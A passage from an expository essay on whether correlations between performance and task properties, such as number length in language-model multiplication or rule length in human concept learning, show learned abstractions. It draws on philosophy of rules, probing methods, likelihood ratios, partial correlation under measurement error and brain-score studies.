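# Whether correlations between performance and properties of a domain show learned abstractions

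## The inference from performance to internal abstractions

Psychologists and AI researchers can rarely observe what a learner has learned, so they infer it from what the learner does. One common method is to vary a general property of a task, such as the length of a rule, the regularity of a grammar or the difficulty of a calculation, and record how performance changes. If the performance of people or programs varies with the property, researchers often conclude that the learner has acquired the corresponding abstraction, such as the rule, the grammar or a procedure that works on every case. Cognitive scientists have argued over this inference for decades, and it now appears regularly in research on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, which is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Training adjusts its numerical settings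 until it predicts text well.

For example, language models become less accurate at multiplication as the numbers get longer. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small language models 16,991 multiplication problems and let them write little more than the answer. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, solved 40% of the problems with two two-digit numbers, 2.6% of those with two three-digit numbers, and 0.8% of those with a three-digit and a four-digit number. Larger models show the same decline, but with longer numbers. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, scored each problem by its "arithmetic load", the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, so that 47 × 36 has a load of 16. GPT-4o fell to 50% accuracy at a load of about 53, slightly more than that of a three-digit by four-digit problem with no zeros. Gemini 3.1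 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to fall only near 360, with pairs of ten-digit numbers.

It is tempting to read such a curve as the record of a pupil who knows long multiplication and makes the occasional slip. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Across the problems tested, the model's accuracy falls as the numbers get longer.
2. A model that used long multiplication, with some chance of error at each step, would show accuracy falling in this way.
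3. So the model has learned long multiplication and uses it.

The same argument can be made for any property P, not just length. The reasoning is that the system's performance varies with P, and the performance of a system that used an abstraction of P would vary in the same way, so the system has the abstraction. This is deductively invalid, because both premises can be true of a system without the abstraction. Defenders can instead offer the argument as an inference to the best explanation, and its strength then depends on what the rival explanations predict.

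### Three explanations of one curve

Suppose first that the model runs the written procedure. Multiplying an m-digit number by an n-digit number takes m × n single-digit products, plus the additions that combine them. If each of N steps fails independently with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is (1 − p)^N. Balter and colleagues use this approximation to relate accuracy to the number of operations. It correctly predicts that Gemma's accuracy falls on larger problems, but it underestimates the drop. A two-by-two-digit problem needs four products and three additions, and a three-by-four-digit problem needs twelve products and eleven additions. An accuracy of 40% on the smaller problem therefore implies about 5% on the larger one, but Gemma's accuracy was 0.8%.

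*A model of errors in transformers*, a paper from January 2026, gives better support for a fixed procedure. It tests a formula that links accuracy to problem length, assuming that a model works in effectively the same way at every length. For adding two numbers, the paper reports that the formula fits Gemini Flash and DeepSeek well but fails completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt made Pro follow one set algorithm, the formula fitted Pro too. So the curve of accuracy against problem length can give some information about whether a system sticks to one method, but it does not identify the method.

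This explanation also depends on the errors, because the correlation that is supposed to reveal a procedure weakens as the system carries out that procedure more reliably. A pocket calculator applies a fully general procedure, and its accuracy does not vary with length until the numbers no longer fit on the display. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy did not vary either, up to a load of 100.

A second explanation is that longer problems may be rarer in the training distribution, which is the source of a network's training examples, including how often each kind occurs. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 8.1 million pairs of a three-digit with a four-digit number, so a body of text can easily cover much of the first set and almost none of the second. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) showed how much exposure could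 matter in GPT-J, an early open model whose training text is public. The model was given numbers below 100 to multiply by numbers up to 50. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the tenth of problems with the most common first numbers than on the tenth with the rarest. It did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23, though both have two digits and long multiplication handles them the same way. The paper measured frequency rather than length, and GPT-J is far less capable than current models. But if longer numbers are also rarer, a model that relies on examples it has seen will get worse with length whether or not it has learned any procedure.

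The third explanation is duller, and I would guess more often overlooked.

Almost any method does worse on longer numbers, because longer problems have longer answers and the scoring requires every digit to be right. A program that picked digits at random would get a one-digit answer right about one time in ten and a four-digit answer about one time in 10,000. Accuracy also falls with systematic methods, of which Balter and colleagues list three: working column by column, splitting 47 × 36 into 40 × 36 and 7 × 36, and rounding, as when 49 × 51 becomes 50² − 1. They conclude that curves of accuracy against load show when models break down, but not which procedure a model favours.

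Models with similar accuracy can also process problems differently. Bolton and colleagues found that two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 56.4% and 60.8% on the same problems. When the first model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the second model and about 44% by chance. A plot of accuracy against length would not show this difference.

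### Performance, properties and abstractions

*Performance* means any measured output of a system on a task, such as accuracy, response time, speed of learning, or the number of reasoning tokens (pieces of text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers). A *domain property* is a feature of the task or its items that a researcher can define without looking inside the system, such as the length of a number, the grammaticality of a sentence, or the computational hardness of a puzzle.

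A *surrogate property* is one that varies with the property of interest across the tested items and could produce the same performance. Frequency in the training text is a surrogate for length. Another is the way digits are grouped when a model reads a number. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. GPT-5's accuracy fell with length, but it was significantly higher when the number of digits was a multiple of three. GPT-5's tokeniser, the component that cuts text into pieces for the network, splits a string of digits into threes, with any remainder as a shorter piece at the end. Most of GPT-5's errors looked like sums in which one number had been shifted relative to the other. A comparison of 60-digit with 61-digit sums could therefore show a drop in accuracy caused more by the grouping than by the extra digit.

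Researchers can sometimes remove a surrogate by design. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that a model asked which of two three-digit numerals was larger answered correctly 97% of the time when one was half the other, and 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. People show a similar effect when they compare digits. In a companion test, the model judged whether the sum of two numerals exceeded a third numeral. Among items where the sum and the third numeral had the same number of digits, accuracy still fell as the quantities got closer, so a difference in length could not have been the cue.

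An *abstraction* is an internal state or procedure that captures what different cases have in common and that a system uses to handle new ones. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, point out that a network trained on tasks made from a rule may learn statistical features that merely accompany the rule. Such a network can do well on new tasks of the same kind, so good test performance is not enough to establish what it has learned.

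### Fitting a rule, responding to a property, using a rule

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammars. The grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both systems of rules *fit* every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each *guides*, or causally shapes, only the speech of the boys who learned it. Quine reserved guidance for people who can state the rule, and doubted the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that speakers follow one of several equivalent grammars without being able to say so. Quine did not rule the idea out, but thought it needed evidence beyond which sentences speakers accept, because equivalent grammars allow the same sentences.

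A system can respond to a property without representing it. A kettle takes longer to boil when it holds more water, so its performance varies systematically with volume, but nothing in a simple kettle represents volume. A system whose accuracy falls with length may likewise be responding to length without representing it.

Zenon Pylyshyn's *Rules and Representations* (1988) distinguishes behaving in accordance with rules from using stored representations of them. Planets, for example, behave in accordance with rules but don't represent them. Early vision behaves as though it assumed that light usually comes from above, but that assumption may be built into the machinery rather than stored as a statement. Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent only if they do so by the same mechanisms.

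Pylyshyn accepted performance as evidence. Suppose two theories predict a person's response times equally well, one by calculating them from an equation and the other because each time reflects the number of mental operations performed. Psychologists would prefer the second, and Pylyshyn agreed with them because response times had helped to validate detailed models of small cognitive processes. In the same talk, he described as decisive the failure of the derivational theory of complexity, according to which a sentence should be harder to process the more grammatical transformations its derivation required. The grammar could describe sentences well even if people did not follow its steps to understand them.

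*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Céline Budding, 2025) adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, which falls between merely conforming to a rule and having the rule written out in symbols. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". Testing it on an animal with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule fits better, but that rule would still only describe the network's behaviour. Tacit knowledge requires a common cause inside the system, one component that produces the whole family of related answers.

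Multiplication illustrates the requirement. Suppose one program stores the answers to all 8,100 two-digit problems, and another works them out from single-digit products. No behavioural test of accuracy on those problems can tell the programs apart, but damaging them can. Damaging whatever yields 7 × 8 = 56 in the second program affects every problem that uses that product, while damaging one stored answer in the first affects only one problem. Budding treats such interventions as the way to distinguish shared causes from memorised pairs. An abstraction in the sense defined above requires the shared cause but not the symbols.

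### Harding's conditions for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turns these distinctions into tests for language models. The tests concern *activations*, the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes an input. According to Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition, and treats the evidence for each as a matter of degree.

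The test for *Information* relies on a *probe*, a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information that they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be smaller than that remaining uncertainty. A probe that predicts well on new inputs therefore guarantees that the information is there.

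Showing that a model *uses* a property requires an intervention. Researchers remove the information about the property, leave the other information as intact as they can, and check whether the model's predictions get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model uses number, removing information about whether the subject is singular or plural should move these probabilities towards 50–50. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model used number, since both verbs are singular.

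Testing for *misrepresentation* requires correcting the suspected error in the model's representation. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher alters the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, changes nothing else, and checks whether the judgement improves.

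Behaviour gives stronger evidence for some of these conditions than for others. A model that reliably chooses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones must carry information about number, or about a proxy for it, somewhere between input and output, but its behaviour doesn't show which of the two it carries, or where. A fall in accuracy with length supports a weaker conclusion, as the kettle example shows. Behaviour can suggest a hypothesis about Use, but Harding's test requires changing the internal state. This is also true of Misrepresentation, because the same wrong product may come from a carry that the network encoded wrongly or from a later step that mishandled a correct one.

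### The same argument with activations

Much of interpretability research, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, repeats this argument with activations in place of performance. A successful probe shows that the activations vary with property P. The argument is that a system that represented and used P would have activations that vary in this way, so the system represents and uses P. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the probe establishes only *decodability*, which means that P can be predicted from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. The probe may also be picking up a surrogate for P.

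In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that reads the value of a number almost perfectly from a model's input embeddings, the vectors that stand for each piece of text before any further processing. This meets Harding's first condition for the input embeddings. But a model with precise values for 47 and 36 in its embeddings could still multiply them by any of the methods above, or badly. Kadlčík and colleagues also showed that the precision of the embeddings, as judged by the probe, accounts for a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, which is another correlation. Finally, they adjusted the embeddings to follow the pattern that the probe had found, and this reduced the errors. Of the three results, this one bears most directly on whether the models use the encoded values.

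## What a correlation can and cannot rule out

Neuroscientists who compare neural networks with brains often infer a shared mechanism from a correlation. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) writes this argument as a syllogism. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then it does what humans do. This model correlates with them, so it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think that nobody really believes its first premise. Tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, invisible to people, can lead an image classifier to label it a gibbon. Humans don't do this, so the premise implies that the classifier's output should not correlate with human behaviour at all. Researchers say instead that the model needs further adjustment.

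Researchers can defend the premise that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with data from people. But inferring the mechanism from the correlation affirms the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if A then B" and B to A. Guest and Martin picture two mantelpiece clocks that look the same from the front, one clockwork and the other digital. Both tell the time, but taking one apart won't show you how the other works. Very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

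The usual reply is that scientists seldom reason by deduction. *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of Socrates, who is always in a foul mood after rising early. A foul mood doesn't prove that Socrates rose early, but it can make early rising more probable. Guest and Martin accept that abduction, or reasoning from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it, has the same logical form as the fallacy. They object that abduction needs a selection of good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that their field may not have one yet.

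*What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?* (Elber-Dorozko, 2026) describes a case where abduction from neural evidence seems to work. Theorists had proposed that animals track which way they are facing with a ring of stable states, one for each direction. Experimenters then found neurons in fruit flies arranged in a physical ring, with a single bump of activity whose position follows the fly's heading. The activity of some mouse neurons also correlates with heading, but those neurons are scattered among others, and a ring appears only after researchers compress the whole population's activity into a few dimensions. Both animals show the correlation, but Elber-Dorozko finds the evidence from the fly much more convincing. It is hard to see why a brain would contain such an orderly ring unless evolution had shaped it to represent direction, whereas the mouse neurons might follow heading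 as a by-product of some other function.

### How much a correlation favours an explanation

Statisticians can put a number on this difference. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. If A is the hypothesis that a system uses an abstraction, S the hypothesis that it uses a surrogate, and E the observed correlation, then

P(A | E) / P(S | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | S)] × [P(A) / P(S)].

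The left-hand side gives the odds of A against S after seeing the evidence, and the last term gives the odds beforehand. The evidence changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio in square brackets. If a surrogate was as likely as the abstraction to produce the correlation, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however strong the correlation is. Similarly, seeing a clock show the correct time gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between a clockwork and a digital mechanism, but it is strong evidence against the clock being painted on the wall.

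A worked example shows how this applies to performance. Suppose that researchers test a system on 100 items, and that P, the property of interest, has a correlation of 0.8 with a surrogate Q. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) P might be the length of the numbers in a multiplication problem, and Q their rarity in the training text. Now compare three systems. The *P-user* relies on P, and its performance correlates with P at 0.7. The *Q-user* relies only on Q, and its performance correlates with Q at 0.7. The *insensitive system* responds to neither. (The signs are left out, since accuracy would fall as either property rose.)

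The Q-user's performance also correlates with P, at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, provided that whatever else affects its performance is unrelated to P. Suppose that the researchers observe a correlation with P above 0.4. To find how probable this is for each system, they can use Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which turns a sample correlation r into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). For 100 items, the standard deviation is 0.102. The cut-off of 0.4 becomes 0.424 and the Q-user's 0.56 becomes 0.633, so the cut-off lies 2.06 standard deviations below what the Q-user would show on average. The Q-user will therefore exceed it with a probability of about 0.98. For the P-user the probability is over 0.999, and for the insensitive system it is about 0.00002.

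The result favours the P-user over the insensitive system by about 50,000 to 1, and over the Q-user by about 1.02 to 1. If all three systems were equally probable at the start, the P-user now has a probability of 50.5% and the Q-user 49.5%. So the correlation rules out the insensitive system but barely distinguishes the P-user from the Q-user. A p-value far below 0.001 is evidence only against the insensitive system.

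Using the exact size of the correlation helps a little. An observed correlation of 0.70 is about 14 times as probable for the P-user as for the Q-user. But this assumes that the researchers know how closely each system would follow the property it uses, and theories of abstraction seldom specify this. For example, if a Q-user's performance correlated with Q at 0.875, it would also correlate with P at 0.70.

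Some philosophers of statistics would say that the hypothesis has not passed a *severe* test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes how the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues applied this standard to the claim that neural networks recognise objects the way people do. They judged the evidence for that claim remarkably weak.

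*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) reasonably argues that scientists need not exclude every surrogate a sceptic could invent, because the mere possibility of an alternative does not defeat the best explanation. But if two kinds of system would produce all the same evidence, that evidence cannot distinguish them, and a researcher who prefers one needs some other reason, such as how the system developed. In the multiplication case, there is particular reason to take the surrogate seriously, because Razeghi and colleagues had already found that GPT-J's accuracy depended strongly on how common the numbers were.

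### Controlling for the surrogate

If researchers can measure Q, they can ask whether performance still varies with P among items that have the same Q. The *partial correlation* estimates this from the three ordinary correlations. Writing Y for performance,

r(PY·Q) = [r(PY) − r(QY) r(PQ)] / √{[1 − r(QY)²] [1 − r(PQ)²]}.

For the Q-user, the numerator is 0.56 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0, so the partial correlation with P is also 0. For the P-user, performance correlates with P at 0.7 and with Q at 0.56, so the numerator is 0.7 − 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.252. Dividing by 0.497 gives a partial correlation of about 0.51. The two systems are easier to tell apart by these values than by their raw correlations with P, which are 0.56 and 0.7.

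This works because the example assumed a perfect measurement of Q. Suppose instead that the measurement has a *reliability* of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in the measured values reflects real differences in Q and the rest is error. Psychologists usually regard that as acceptable for a questionnaire. Every correlation with Q then shrinks by a factor of √0.8, or 0.894. The Q-user's correlation with Q falls from 0.7 to 0.626, and the correlation between P and Q falls from 0.8 to 0.716, while the Q-user's correlation with P stays at 0.56. The formula now gives

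(0.56 − 0.626 × 0.716) / √[(1 − 0.392)(1 − 0.512)] = 0.112 / 0.545 ≈ 0.21.

The Q-user still does not use P. The partial correlation is positive because controlling for the noisy measure of Q removes only part of Q's influence, and P correlates with the part that remains.

Collecting more data makes this worse. With 100 items, a standard test would find the Q-user's partial correlation significant about half the time. With 1,000 items, it would almost every time, and the researchers would confidently and wrongly conclude that the system uses P.

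Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show that the problem is general in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In one of their simulations, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Over 120 simulated days, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33, still highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions, the spurious relationship persisted after controlling for the ratings 92% of the time.

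They also calculated how often such tests give false positives in more typical research, where the nominal rate is 5%. With 3,000 observations, a reliability of 0.4 and correlations of 0.3 among the variables, the actual rate was 48%. With a reliability of 0.8, it was 16%. Very unreliable measures caused fewer false positives than moderately unreliable ones, but only because almost nothing reached significance.

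In research on language models, the surrogate tends to be the variable measured with error. Researchers can count the digits in a number exactly, but when the developer keeps the training text private, they may have to use some other collection of text to estimate how often the number appeared in training. Controlling for the surrogate imperfectly will usually leave some of its influence attributed to length, and therefore to the abstraction.

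Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which model measurement error explicitly. In the worked example, a researcher who knew the reliability was 0.8 could divide the measured correlations with Q by 0.894, recover the true values of 0.7 and 0.8, and again get a partial correlation of 0. A researcher who guessed the reliability wrongly would get a different answer. Neither method corrects for a surrogate that nobody has thought to measure.

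It is often better to choose test items for which P and Q are uncorrelated than to correct for Q statistically. The Q-user's performance then won't correlate with P. Matching tasks on their statistics applies the same idea. In an existing test set where P and Q correlate at 0.8, most long problems are also rare, and both explanations predict low accuracy on them. The long but common problems and the short but rare ones are more informative, because the two explanations predict different results for them. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can fit human data well overall and still fail on the few contrasts that an experiment was designed to test.

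### Correlations across models

Researchers can make the same inference by comparing models instead of items, testing whether models with more of some property resemble the brain more closely. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) did this in *The neural architecture of language*, using 43 language models and three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. Two sets came from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and the third came from electrodes placed on the brain.

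For each model, they fit a linear regression on part of the material to predict the brain's responses from the model's activations. They then correlated its predictions with the actual responses to the rest. Because brain recordings are noisy, they divided this correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation any predictor could reach, which gave the model's "brain score". GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, scored close to 100% on two of the datasets and 32% on the third.

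Models that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Brain scores did not correlate with performance on GLUE, a collection of other language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as strong evidence that the human language system is optimised for prediction.

The comparison with GLUE is a real control because, if brain scores rose with any kind of language skill, they should have correlated with performance on the GLUE tasks too, and the difference between the two correlations was highly reliable. But next-word prediction performance might still reflect something else that GLUE does not measure well, such as the models' architecture, the arrangement of their layers and connections. GPT2-xl already had an average brain score of about 51% before any training, when its weights were random,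 and across the 43 models the untrained scores correlated with the trained ones at 0.74. Many of the models were also closely related, and even if all 43 had been independent, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.44 would run from about 0.16 to 0.65.

Antonello and Huth (2024) proposed a different surrogate in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. They suggested that models trained to predict words may fit the brain well because the training gives them features that are useful for many purposes, including prediction. To test this, they used functional MRI to record five people as each listened to about five hours of podcasts. They compared the recordings with 97 representations of the same stories, taken from language models, translation models, simpler word vectors and programs that label parts of speech. Brain fit correlated with next-word prediction at 0.847,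 which replicated the earlier finding but was a much higher correlation. They also scored each representation for generality, meaning how well it could be used to predict the other 96. Generality correlated with brain fit at 0.864, which was not significantly different from the correlation for next-word prediction.

For their third comparison, they deliberately chose an absurd case. They measured how well each representation could predict the internal features of a program that translates English into German, and these scores correlated with brain fit at 0.780. The same reasoning used to argue that the brain understands language by prediction would imply that it understands English by translating it into German, even though none of the listeners spoke German fluently.

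Partial correlation would be little help here. Controlling for generality would remove the correlation between prediction and brain fit only if prediction and generality correlated at about 0.98 (0.847 divided by 0.864). Any lower correlation would leave a positive partial correlation for prediction. But some error in the generality scores would also leave a positive partial correlation, even if only generality mattered.

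Antonello and Huth therefore compared layers within GPT-2 to separate prediction from generality. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, while the middle layers transfer best to other representations. Brain fit peaked between 60% and 80% of the way through the network and then fell steeply. In the twelve-layer small version of GPT-2, the ninth layer fitted best, and adding the twelfth explained no significant further variation in the responses anywhere in the cortex. This comparison is much more informative than the correlations across all 97 representations, because the two explanations predict different results here, and the results matched the explanation based on generality.

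They claim only that the correlation would very likely have appeared whether or not the brain works by prediction, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. They do not present this as evidence against the prediction theory. The brain might predict ideas instead of words, and functional MRI might be too coarse to pick up the predictions. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) broke models' activations down into separate features and found that general features, rather than idiosyncratic ones, predict brain responses. That fits the generality explanation, but it is another correlation, and a brain that learned by prediction might well develop general features too.

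Existing models are a poor sample for settling the question because they differ in many ways at once. Shah and colleagues argue that a good fit from a single model is at most proof of possibility, and they recommend comparing models that differ in one controlled respect, such as the training objective. Schrimpf and colleagues considered retraining many models on many different tasks, but in 2021 this was too expensive.

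### When the correlation is missing

A missing correlation can be stronger evidence than one that appears. If any system that used the abstraction would have to show the correlation, we can deduce that a system without the correlation does not use the abstraction. In the worked example, the P-user would produce an observed correlation below 0.2 less than once in a billion tests.

An abstraction predicts a pattern of performance only together with an assumption about how using the abstraction affects the measurement, which Shah and colleagues call a linking hypothesis. The failure of the derivational theory of complexity counted against a linking hypothesis, not against the grammar itself.

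A system that uses the abstraction would often show no correlation, as with the pocket calculator. Gemini 3.1 Pro's perfect accuracy on shorter problems could come from a reliable procedure or from a very large store of remembered answers, and accuracy alone can't show which. Scores that stay at zero are just as uninformative.

The test may also be too weak to detect a real correlation. Suppose a system uses P, but its performance is so noisy that the true correlation is only 0.3. With 20 items, a standard test would detect this about a quarter of the time. The result would be non-significant about 75% of the time, compared with 95% for a system that ignored P, so a non-significant result favors the hypothesis that the system ignores P by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3. A narrow range of items also makes a correlation harder to detect. If performance correlates with P at 0.7 over a wide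 range of lengths, then halving the spread of lengths, with everything else unchanged, lowers the correlation to 0.44, and halving it again lowers it to 0.24.

A surrogate can hide a correlation as well as create one. For example, zeros make multiplication easier. If the longer numbers in a test set also contained more zeros, the performance of a model that used long multiplication, with occasional slips, might not decline with length.

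Researchers can guard against some of these problems with *positive controls*, cases where they know a relationship exists and check that their method finds it. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, ran 414 comparisons between language models' features and brain recordings, and required the features to predict the recordings better than both a simple baseline and the best of several tough controls. One of these controls shifted the model's own features in time, so they no longer lined up with the words being heard. The real features beat the baseline in 196 comparisons, but they did not beat both the baseline and the best control in any. As a positive control, Jia planted an artificial signal in simulated data, and it passed every test, so the method was capable of a positive result.

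Jia also tested whether the pattern of a model's fit across brain areas matched the pattern found between brains, but the positive controls had mixed results. In one dataset, a brain's pattern from one recording session matched its pattern from another in 744 of 864 comparisons. In a second dataset, recorded while people listened to a podcast, one person's pattern did not reliably match another's. A language model's failure on that dataset is therefore weak evidence against the model.

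## Concept learning and the length of a rule

Psychologists can invent a category, define it exactly and measure the definition's length, so category learning is a good place to test whether abstractions can be inferred from performance. A *Boolean concept* is a category defined by a logical rule over two-valued features, such as "black and not square". If people make more mistakes on concepts with longer rules, that would seem to show that they learn a concept by working out its rule.

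Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins devised the standard test in 1961. They took eight objects that differed in three two-valued features and asked people to learn which four belonged to a category. There are 70 ways to split eight objects into two labelled groups of four, but *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains that only six are structurally distinct. For example, a category of black objects has the same structure as a category of large ones.

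Suppose that the objects are black or white, square or triangular, and large or small. Each then has a three-digit code, with a 1 for black, a 1 for square and a 1 for large, so that 101 is a large black triangle. The six types are:

| Type | Objects in the category | In words |
|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | white objects |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | white triangles and black squares |
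| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | small white objects and large triangles |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | the small white triangle and everything that differs from it in one feature |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | white objects, but with the large black square in place of the large white one |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | objects whose code has an even number of 1s |

Shepard and colleagues found that adults learned Type I most easily, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI. People could have memorised the eight labels separately, but then all six types should have been equally hard. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, which describes an online replication, notes that researchers often take the differences in difficulty to imply that people form a more abstract conception of the category, such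 as an explicit rule.

### Boolean complexity

Jacob Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed an exact measure of how complex a concept is: the length of the shortest formula equivalent to it. Let a stand for black, b for square and c for large. A prime means "not", two letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". The most long-winded formula for Type II simply lists its four members:

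a′b′c′ + a′b′c + abc′ + abc.

This has 12 *literals*, or appearances of a feature or its negation. The first two members differ only in size, and so do the last two, so we can factor the formula:

a′b′(c′ + c) + ab(c′ + c).

Every object is either small or large, which makes c′ + c true of everything, and we can drop it:

a′b′ + ab.

No shorter formula is equivalent, so Type II has a Boolean complexity of 4. Feldman calculated complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for Types I through VI, exactly matching their order of difficulty.

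Feldman then tested 41 types of concept, in six families. Each concept had three or four features and divided the objects into members and non-members, with two, three or four objects in the smaller group. The 215 participants saw drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. A screen showed every possible amoeba, with members of the species in the top half and non-members in the bottom half. It stayed up for five seconds per object in the smaller group. Participants then saw the same amoebas one at a time and said whether each was a member. Where the groups were unequal, Feldman tested the concept once with the smaller group as the species and once with the larger.

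Accuracy fell as complexity rose, and it was higher when the smaller group was the species. Together, they explained about 50% of the variance. With the two labellings averaged, complexity explained between 37% and 98% of the variance within single families, but two families contained only three types each, and a straight line can easily fit three points by chance. Feldman concluded that the more people can compress a concept, the better they learn it, but acknowledged that much of the variation remained unexplained.

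Psychologists had found that people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square", though each rule has two literals. This seemed to show that logical complexity could not predict difficulty. Feldman pointed out that both rules separate one kind of object from the other three. They differ only in which side is labelled the category, so a preference for small categories can account for the result.

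Feldman's participants had seen every object with its label before the test began. The experiment therefore measured how well they remembered how the objects were sorted, not whether they could apply a rule to new objects. Someone who remembered the pictures and confused similar ones would also do better on some types of concept than on others.

### Shorter formulas and longer rules

Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman relied on heuristics such as factoring. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) used a procedure based partly on the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard way of simplifying logical formulas. For some of the six types, the resulting complexities were notably different from Feldman's, and the corrected values did not predict the order of difficulty.

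Type III shows how this can happen. Its full list is

a′b′c′ + a′b′c + a′bc′ + ab′c.

Feldman combined the first three members and left the last one alone, giving a′(bc)′ + ab′c, with six literals. But we can pair the first member with the third and the second with the fourth:

a′c′(b′ + b) + b′c(a′ + a) = a′c′ + b′c.

This formula has only four literals. Type IV can similarly be reduced to five, as a′(b′ + c′) + b′c′. The complexities of the six types become 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, so Type III should be as easy to learn as Type II, and Types III, IV and V should differ in difficulty. Shepard and colleagues found neither result.

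The old and new lengths still correlate at 0.96 across the six types, so a researcher who looked only for a correlation between length and difficulty would hardly notice the mistake. The mistake matters because Feldman had claimed to predict the order of difficulty precisely.

Psychologists later used another minimisation procedure to revise the complexity of 148 of the 253 concepts in a larger catalogue that Feldman had compiled. In new experiments, they found that participants tended to settle on similar rules, which were longer than necessary. The rules were consistent with RULEX, a model of a learner who tries simple rules first and then adds exceptions.

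Feldman's six-literal formula for Type III happens to look like a rule of this kind: white objects, except the large square, plus the large black triangle. I suspect that the original lengths predicted difficulty so well partly because some of the formulas were longer than necessary in the same way that people's rules are. If so, the results would support the idea that people use rules, but not that they find the shortest ones.

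The length of a formula also depends on the available connectives. Feldman allowed only "and", "or" and "not". If we add "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both, Type II needs two literals and Type VI needs three. Type III still needs four, although people find it much easier than Type VI. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* cites a theorem that changing the language alters the length of a description by at most a fixed constant. This constant matters little for very complex concepts, but it can matter a great deal when the lengths run only from 1 to 10.

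### The same order without a formula

Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, predicted the usual order from the objects alone. They calculated how uncertain an observer would be about an object's category after learning some of its features. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when both categories are equally likely and 0 when the observer is sure.

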